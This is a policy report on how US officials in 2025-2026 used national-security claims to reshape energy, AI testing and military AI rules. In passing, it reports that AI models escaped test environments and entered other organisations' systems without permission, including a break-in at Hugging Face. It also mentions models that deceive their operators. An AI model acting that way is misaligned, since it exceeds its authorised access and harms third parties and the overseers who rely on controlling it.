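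The Endangered Species Committee granted its first security exemption on 31 March 2026, for oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued that environmental lawsuits were "beginning to chill oil and gas development", E&E News reported in *Trump officials focus on litigation in endangered species exemption*. The threat he described was lawsuits to enforce the Endangered Species Act, not an enemy's actions, and a future secretary could make the same argument for any industry that supplies the armed forces and faces lawsuits. A judge refused to postpone the committee's meeting, according to Newsday, and opponents have since challenged the exemption in court.

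### Emergency electricity orders and the Defense Production Act

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order power plants to run during a war, or when he determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or "other causes". Officials can therefore use it without mentioning national security. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last up to 90 days, and he can renew it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), the Department of Energy used this power for 39 events between 2000 and October 2026, of which 23 were weather-related.

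The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president several powers over industry. Its definition of "national defense" includes energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. The definition does not name AI, so a president who used the Act for AI would have to connect it to something the definition covers.

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept government orders and fill them before those of other customers, if he considers this "necessary or appropriate" for national defence. Under Title III, he can fund new capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. He must normally first determine that the product is essential to national defence, that industry would not supply it in time without help, and that government support is the most practical solution. Title VII lets him demand information from companies.

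Presidents have used the Act both to check AI developers and to help them. In October 2023, Biden used it in an order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In April 2026, he issued five Title III determinations on energy, covering the grid, large-scale energy projects, petroleum, coal and natural gas, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour.

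### Secrecy and national security systems

Classification limits who can check a security claim. Under President Barack Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, officials may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and they can describe the damage its release could reasonably be expected to cause. They may not classify it to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. People can sue for release under the Freedom of Information Act, but judges give substantial weight to the agency's sworn explanation and seldom overrule the agency.

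The government can therefore classify its own tests of a frontier model, but generally not the model itself if a private company built it. If it classified the tests, outsiders could not use them to judge whether the model was safe, or whether a rival's model was as far ahead as officials claimed.

National security systems are also exempt from the main federal safeguards on AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, told civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and provide human oversight. These instructions do not cover AI that is part of a national security system, which the law defines as one used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work, or one critical to a military or intelligence mission. Routine business software, such as payroll, does not count as mission-critical.

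The agency that runs a system decides whether it fits this definition, and outsiders have no obvious way to contest the decision in court. Exempt systems may still have safeguards, because the president can set separate rules for them. Defence officials can also designate an AI supplier a supply-chain risk and exclude it from certain contracts.

### How courts weigh security claims

A security claim can help the government even if the government has broken the law. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups sued to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because the sound can harm whales and other marine mammals. A lower court ordered the Navy to turn off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and to reduce the sonar's power in certain sea conditions. The Supreme Court lifted both restrictions.

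A judge considering an injunction must weigh the harm to each side and the public interest. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on sworn statements from senior officers that the restrictions would make it harder to train crews to find quiet enemy submarines. He concluded that the harm to training outweighed the possible harm to the animals the plaintiffs studied and observed. The Court did not decide whether the Navy had violated environmental law, because it would have lifted the restrictions either way. Roberts added that military interests do not always prevail.

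*Winter* helps the government most when officers can explain how a particular restriction would weaken a particular operation. It would help less in defending a commercial data centre or a private rocket launch, where the military benefit is indirect.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) concerned whether a president had the power to act at all. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that troops needed the steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given it to Truman. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to take property, but the government admitted that it had not met the Act's conditions.

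Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had rejected a general power to seize factories in labour disputes, so Truman's power was at its weakest. The Court could rule against him without doubting that steel mattered to the war.

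### Data centres and their power supply

Data centres train and run AI models, and large ones can use as much electricity as a city. On 20 January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency, saying that inadequate energy supplies threatened national security. In July he signed Executive Order 14318 to speed up permits for data centres, mainly those that need more than 100 megawatts for AI. He justified the order by citing the need to lead in technologies essential to national security, but most of the order's instructions relied on ordinary environmental and land laws.

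| Measure | Legal authority | Role of the security claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Interior Department cut environmental reviews of many energy projects to 14 or about 28 days (April 2025) | Emergency review procedures | Part of the legal basis, through the declared emergency |
| Trump exempted 71 coal plants from newer toxic air limits (2025) | Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | Legal basis |
| The Energy Department ordered retiring power plants to stay open (from May 2025) | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Political reason; the legal basis was an electricity emergency |
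| The Army Corps of Engineers named data centres in a general permit for building on small areas of wetland (January 2026) | Clean Water Act | Political reason |
| The Energy Department offered money for power lines (October 2026) | Defense Production Act, Title III | Legal basis |

Only the wetlands permit dealt with data centres directly. The other measures concerned the electricity supply that data centres share with homes and factories, so it is hard to say how much each one helped AI. But on the day Trump exempted the first 68 coal plants, he also signed an order describing coal as critical to meeting demand from AI data centres.

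Opponents have challenged several of these measures. Fifteen states sued in May 2025 over the use of the energy emergency to speed up permits, arguing that no emergency existed. Environmental groups are fighting exemptions in court, including those for coal.

The clearest ruling so far concerns the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which its owner planned to close in 2025. The regional grid operator had approved the closure without identifying a reliability risk. In May 2025, the Energy Department ordered the plant to stay open, apparently without a request from the grid operator, and then repeatedly renewed the order. *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (Danis, 2026), an opinion piece against the orders, puts the cost to Midwestern electricity customers at up to $180 million by March 2026. Customers would have to pay even if a court overturned the orders.

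Government lawyers told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the emergency included demand from planned data centres and that the Secretary of Energy had "sole discretion" to decide how much risk was too much, according to Utility Dive. Michigan and the other challengers replied that an emergency is sudden and imminent, and that long-range planning should deal with slower problems, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

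Electricity demand is growing. In July 2025, the Energy Department projected that peak demand would rise by 101 gigawatts by 2030, with data centres responsible for 50 of them. It estimated that the number of hours per year without enough power could rise from 8.1 to 817 if planned plant closures went ahead and little new capacity replaced them. But the Congressional Research Service quotes the department's caution that grid operators would not let demand grow enough to cause such shortages. The department offered the figures to show where the country needs more capacity, which is closer to a planning problem than an emergency.

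In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit struck down the Campbell order. The court limited the power to risks that require an immediate response specifically from the Energy Department, and held that planned closures are normally a matter for state regulators. The judges wrote that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). In December, the court rejected the department's bid to overturn that decision (Howland 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*).

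The ruling weakens the legal case for similar orders covering plants in other states. It does not affect the wetlands permit or the grid funding, which are based on other statutes. In one October award, the Energy Department offered up to $50 million for a project to carry more power to customers in Virginia and West Virginia, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

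### What still needs Congress

A president who makes a security claim still needs Congress to provide the money. The October award came from $1 billion that Congress had set aside in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies under Title III also normally require an act of Congress once they total more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall, but loans and loan guarantees do not. The president can waive that requirement during a declared national emergency, but he cannot spend money that Congress has not provided.

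Congress also decides how long some of these powers last. It has renewed parts of the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, and let them lapse in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The president cannot extend the Act, however serious he believes the threat is. He also cannot use the Clean Air Act exemption to repeal a standard, because each exemption expires after two years unless he renews it.

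A security claim gives the federal government fewer legal powers over civilian AI than over space launches. 51 U.S.C. 50905 lets the government waive parts of the launch licensing rules. AI models need no such licence, so a president has little to waive. He also cannot preempt state AI laws simply by declaring that they endanger national security.

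## Civilian AI rules changed in the name of dominance

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he had few federal AI rules to remove. He revoked the main reporting requirement on his first day and later opposed regulation by the states, which were writing most of the country's AI laws. But in 2026, after Anthropic built a model that could break into widely used software, his administration increased federal oversight. It began asking to see the most capable models before release, and in June it temporarily took two of them off the market.

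| Subject | End of Biden's term | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs and safety tests | Developers had to report to the Commerce Department | No federal duty |
| Federal tests before release | Voluntary agreements with the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary agreements with the renamed institute, and a voluntary scheme led by security agencies |
| Publishing federal test results | The institute published some reports | The White House has reportedly told it to stop |
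| Holding back a release | No federal practice | Export controls on two Anthropic models; a request to OpenAI to limit a launch |
| State AI laws | No federal campaign against them | Federal litigation, threats to grants and proposals for preemption |
| Company promises | Voluntary commitments made to Biden in 2023 | An accord signed with Trump in September 2026 |

### The reporting duties of 2023

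Under the Defense Production Act, Biden required reports from companies that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, that corresponds to a model with roughly 1 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Companies had to report how they protected the model's files from theft and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

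These duties required developers to report test results but gave officials no power to block the release of a model that did badly. The system had also barely started when Biden left office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finished it, and few if any models had publicly crossed the threshold.

Little was lost immediately when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but its duties would have mattered more as models grew. If they had still applied in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its hacking-capable model, the government would probably have had a legal right to the company's test results, but officials instead had to negotiate for access.

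### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

Biden's Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it tested some of their models before release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but his own instructions also rested on security. He told the centre to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and to resist foreign regulation of American companies.

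CAISI changed less than its new name suggests. It kept its voluntary agreements with developers and still assesses advanced models for cyber and biological risks before wide use, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. Its mission no longer includes work on wider social harms.

A larger change came in June 2026, when National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the tests continue but the results now stay inside the government. Both accounts come from minor news outlets. If they are right, CAISI's findings can still inform officials and the companies concerned, but customers and independent researchers can't use them to check developers' claims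 about their models.

### What the AI Action Plan did to regulation

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked federal agencies to revise or repeal rules that hindered AI. It also recommended that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, and that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work.

In the plan, the White House also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to review investigations and settlements from the Biden years that might "unduly burden AI innovation". The commission acted on this recommendation in December 2025, when it set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The order had barred Rytr from selling a service that generated reviews. This loosened oversight, but the connection to national security is remote, since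 fake product reviews have little to do with competition with China.

The plan also called for more control in some areas. The White House wanted CAISI to evaluate frontier models for security risks and federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to keep federal agencies from buying AI models that he considered ideologically biased. The administration therefore did not object to every rule about what models may do or produce.

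### State laws, the courts and preemption

Trump issued his order against state AI laws after Republican legislators failed to attach a moratorium to must-pass bills, as Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. Members of both parties opposed the first draft of the order after it leaked, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and the White House delayed and revised it.

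The White House justified the final version of the order, from December 2025, by linking AI leadership to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to bring the lawsuits against states. He also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state laws it considered too burdensome and threatened to withhold part of a federal broadband fund from states that had them. The laws he wanted examined included those that compel developers to disclose information, which put state safety-reporting laws at risk.

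The revision added limits to the request for legislation. Trump's advisers were to draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws but leave several subjects to the states, including child safety and the states' own purchases of AI. Those limits apply only to the proposed bill and do not stop the Attorney General from suing over a state law on those subjects.

Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against Colorado brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. Colorado's law concerns algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI that treats people unfairly in decisions such as hiring or lending. The security argument against the law is indirect, holding that compliance costs may slow American developers, which may help China. In court, the government has to prove only that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, not that it would have these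 effects.

States are still legislating on AI. State and local lawmakers of both parties said they had no plans to stop, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would bar the administration from using federal money to carry out the order. By June 2026, members of both parties had circulated a draft that would set federal rules for AI and temporarily preempt some state laws. The moratorium, by contrast, would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In August, the liberal Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to begin work on a federal framework for frontier models.

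### The signing that Trump called off

The pressure for federal testing came from a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and applications without human help. The company shared it with 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed a plan to share it with another 70 because of national security concerns and because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all.

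Within weeks, the National Cyber Director's office was meeting with technology companies and their trade groups. Officials considered having the Pentagon test models before federal, state or local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). By May, they had drafted an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 90 days of access to models before release.

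Trump planned to sign the AI executive order on 21 May but called off the signing that day. He said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI, as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) also links the delay to worries about overregulation.

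Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable changes. He had cut the access period from 90 days to 30, though some in industry had wanted 14, and had added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials consulted. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. The argument about the lead therefore shortened the access period but left the scheme in place.

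### How Executive Order 14409 works

The signed order calls for a scheme that runs in four steps:

1. Security officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, decides after consulting other officials.
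3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as utilities can strengthen their defences early.

The 30-day period in the White House text ends when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners. This could be well before public release, which news reports often give as the end of the period. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order. Trump did not specify what happens if the tests show that a model is dangerous.

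Section 3(c) of Trump's order rules out a mandatory licence, and another clause prevents people from suing the government to enforce the order. Neither a company seeking a prompt decision nor a member of the public seeking a test can therefore sue under it.

The scheme covers only some of the risks from frontier models. It selects models by their cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its operators, would not qualify on those grounds. A powerful hacking model is a security concern because criminals or foreign agents could use it. It is also a safety concern if it might attack computers against its developer's wishes, but the order does not require the NSA to test for that. The rest of the order concerns cyber defence. For example, the Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws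 and release fixes.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment, though the government's AI Safety Institute had already done such tests. The order added a secret threshold and a central role for an intelligence agency, so an American developer has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret threshold with the public criteria in the European Union's AI Act. Under the EU law, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, so a developer can work out in advance whether its model is likely to be covered.

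An order that promotes AI dominance can also let the government inspect new models without much contradiction. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Trump's order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. Someone who sees AI as a race could want early access so that American networks can be repaired before a rival acquires a similar model. The reasoning behind the Atomic Energy Act was similar.

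### Export controls and the meaning of "voluntary"

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that section 3(c) does not mention export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. A model that met the NSA's threshold would be a strong candidate for these controls. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls without waiting for the threshold. They applied to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5.

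The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice, it cut off everyone's access to both models, probably because a company that sells a model over the internet cannot easily tell which users are foreign. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company made them available again.

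On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day. Google later said it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

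The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. It bases this on the order of events, in which the government punished one developer and, two weeks later, another developer agreed to a request it disliked. The article concedes that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. The think tank is a persistent opponent of Trump, but the main facts come from OpenAI's statements and an official action.

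"Licensing" is an imprecise term for this process because a licensing system normally has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. In June 2026, AI developers had no standard comparable to the FAA's casualty limit, which launch companies can design their rockets to meet. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based" and blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this pattern of intervening in particular companies without stated rules "shadow AI policy."

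The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Center for American Progress imagines officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. It has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not find out if it had, because the government has not published how it chooses partners.

### The framework since August

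The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August staff went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House did not intend to publish it. Sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Those present also discussed models that anyone can download, which are a difficult case because a developer can't recall them once people have copies. The outcome of that discussion is not public.

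Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticised the decision to hide the framework. There is a reasonable case for keeping the cyber tests themselves secret, because developers could train models to pass published questions and attackers might learn from them. The case is much weaker for keeping the procedure secret, including who may apply, how long a decision takes and what happens when officials and a developer disagree.

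The government has released little about the framework since. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

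*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who could read it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent, but the gaps he lists are easy to confirm. Without knowing how many models were tested, what the results were, or whether developers changed any release because of a test, outsiders cannot say whether the framework has made anyone safer or has slowed American companies, which was Trump's worry in May.

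### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, the day he ordered agencies to adopt the term "Super Intelligence", Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies. The signers were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

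- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems

The companies also agreed to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission.

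The accord covers more kinds of harm than Executive Order 14409. It deals with models that act against their developers' wishes, and it applies during training as well as before release. But it is much weaker than Biden's revoked order in one respect, because the auditors report to the company's board and nobody has to send the results to the government. It also provides no penalty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

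The accord's value depends on who the auditors are and what they may see, and it leaves both largely to the companies. Amodei described it to reporters as only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said it showed the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The signers acknowledge in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so they have at least accepted in principle that such rules could be mandatory. Vice President JD Vance nevertheless presented the accord as evidence for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

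### State duties, the FTC and California's lawsuit

Developers still have legal duties under state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order. Companies above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

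The California law therefore restores the collection of some of the information that Trump stopped collecting in 2025, and makes part of it public. It does not let the state block a model's release. Its definition of a critical incident is narrow, because most of the listed cases involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody might not count.

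The FTC has opened an inquiry under its ordinary power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A year earlier, the White House had wanted the commission to avoid burdening AI companies. The inquiry could give the September accord some legal force, because the FTC has long treated broken public promises as deception. But its consumer-protection powers fit some failures better than others. If a model attacks a third party, for example, the company may not have misled any customers.

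California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). What OpenAI's managers knew is likely to matter. Basu recounts a September New York Times report that executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Although a lawsuit comes after the harm, it can force a company to produce internal records, and a ruling against OpenAI would give other developers a financial reason to test more carefully. A federal preemption law might block similar suits, depending on how Congress worded it.

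### What the midterms change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The quickest effect will be on access to information, because committee chairs can issue subpoenas. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). The unpublished testing framework is an obvious target, though the administration may withhold parts of it, citing classification.

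Legislation will be harder. Transformer judged after the election that strong AI laws had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Members of Congress already have bills to start from, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure, court review and a congressional override. That would expand the government's formal power over AI while limiting the informal power it used in June.

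If Trump vetoes a bill, it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to protect state AI laws in 2025 far exceeded two thirds, but senators only had to agree to remove a moratorium on them. To pass a testing law over a veto, members of Congress would have to agree on which models to test, who should test them and what happens to a model that fails.

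## Military and intelligence AI: faster adoption and control of the system

Military and intelligence agencies have their own rules for AI because civilian safeguards do not cover national security systems. Trump replaced many of those agencies' rules when he signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, in June 2026. By then the Pentagon had been arguing with Anthropic for months over whether the company could forbid two military uses of its models. Both the memorandum and the dispute concern who controls an AI system once soldiers and analysts depend on it.

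### What NSM-25 required

Biden wanted security agencies to adopt AI faster, but within published limits. The full title of his memorandum, NSM-25, begins with American leadership in AI and ends with its "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness", according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The limits were in a companion framework, which banned some uses, classed others as high-impact and set minimum precautions, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy rights.

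Among other things, the framework barred agencies from using AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- replace the human in steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

High-impact uses included identifying people in real time for military action using only biometrics, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. An agency could use AI for these purposes if it first assessed the risks, tested the system in realistic conditions and trained its operators, and if a person oversaw the results. Its chief AI officer could waive a precaution that would seriously impede critical operations.

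Agencies mostly policed themselves under this system, with little outside oversight. But the list of bans was public, so members of Congress and journalists could compare an agency's conduct against it. The framework formally stayed in force for the first 16 months of Trump's second term.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which ended the framework too. In a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, officials complained that NSM-25 had imposed "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Trump set out the new policy under four pillars:

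- Adoption: agencies are to find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: they are to build on commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and develop their own only where those will not do.
- Assurance: they are to make sure that AI systems work as intended and that no supplier can switch them off.
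- Accountability: they may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

Assurance requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, terms the White House defined. The model that identifies vehicles in drone footage, for example, is reliable if it performs as required in the conditions it was built for, and robust if it still does so in unforeseen conditions such as smoke or snow. It is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour towards the objectives they choose, and controllable if they can monitor what it does and correct it. These requirements concern safety as well as security, so NSPM-11 does more than call for faster adoption.

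EPIC objects that Trump removed the guardrails, and it is right about the specific bans. Biden's framework banned particular uses of AI, such as guessing a person's religion from their face, whether or not another law did. NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which was already against the rules by definition. EPIC also points out that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when noncitizens have privacy rights too. But the same paragraph of the memorandum requires agencies to respect the Constitution, which protects both groups.

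Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first", and finds that civil liberties are weakly enforced. The memorandum's text supports this finding. It requires an agency head who keeps a contract with a disfavoured company to report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, but contains no similar duty to report unlawful surveillance. Trump did ask for reporting requirements in a governance policy that officials were to write later.

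*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary by two former officials, is more favourable. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He notes that it moves model testing into the security agencies, whereas Biden had relied on voluntary testing through a civilian standards body. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change", because both presidents made humans in the chain of command responsible for AI. But he questions whether this White House will follow its own text. According to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, also welcomed the memorandum.

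These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Horowitz mainly discusses military responsibility, where little changed on paper, while EPIC discusses individual rights, where a published list of bans disappeared. The documents that Trump told officials to write by September and October will determine whether anything replaces that list.

### The deadlines

| Due | Task | Does the memorandum require publication? |
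|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | No, but the 2023 version is public |
| 3 September 2026 | Write a governance policy for AI in national security systems | No |
| 3 September 2026 | Issue a classified annex | No; it is secret |
| 3 October 2026 | Change procurement so that agencies quickly get the newest models from several suppliers | No |
| 3 October 2026 | Submit standard methods for testing AI | "Where appropriate", after White House review |

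The governance policy matters most for EPIC's objection. Trump wanted it to match the civilian safeguards as closely as possible, but only "to the extent appropriate". The policy could therefore bring back testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses, but it could also exempt most of the security agencies' work.

It is unclear which deadlines officials met. The updated Directive 3000.09 does not appear to have been released by early December 2026, three months after it was due. Agencies could have finished the other documents on time without announcing it.

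### Human judgement over the use of force

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is its main policy on autonomous weapons. The directive defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before the armed forces use them. Some defensive systems are exempt from these reviews, such as guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship.

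The 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise appropriate judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and then let the weapon find targets itself. Small Wars Journal expected the update to relax the rules for lower-risk systems while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems", but the 2023 directive contained no such blanket requirement.

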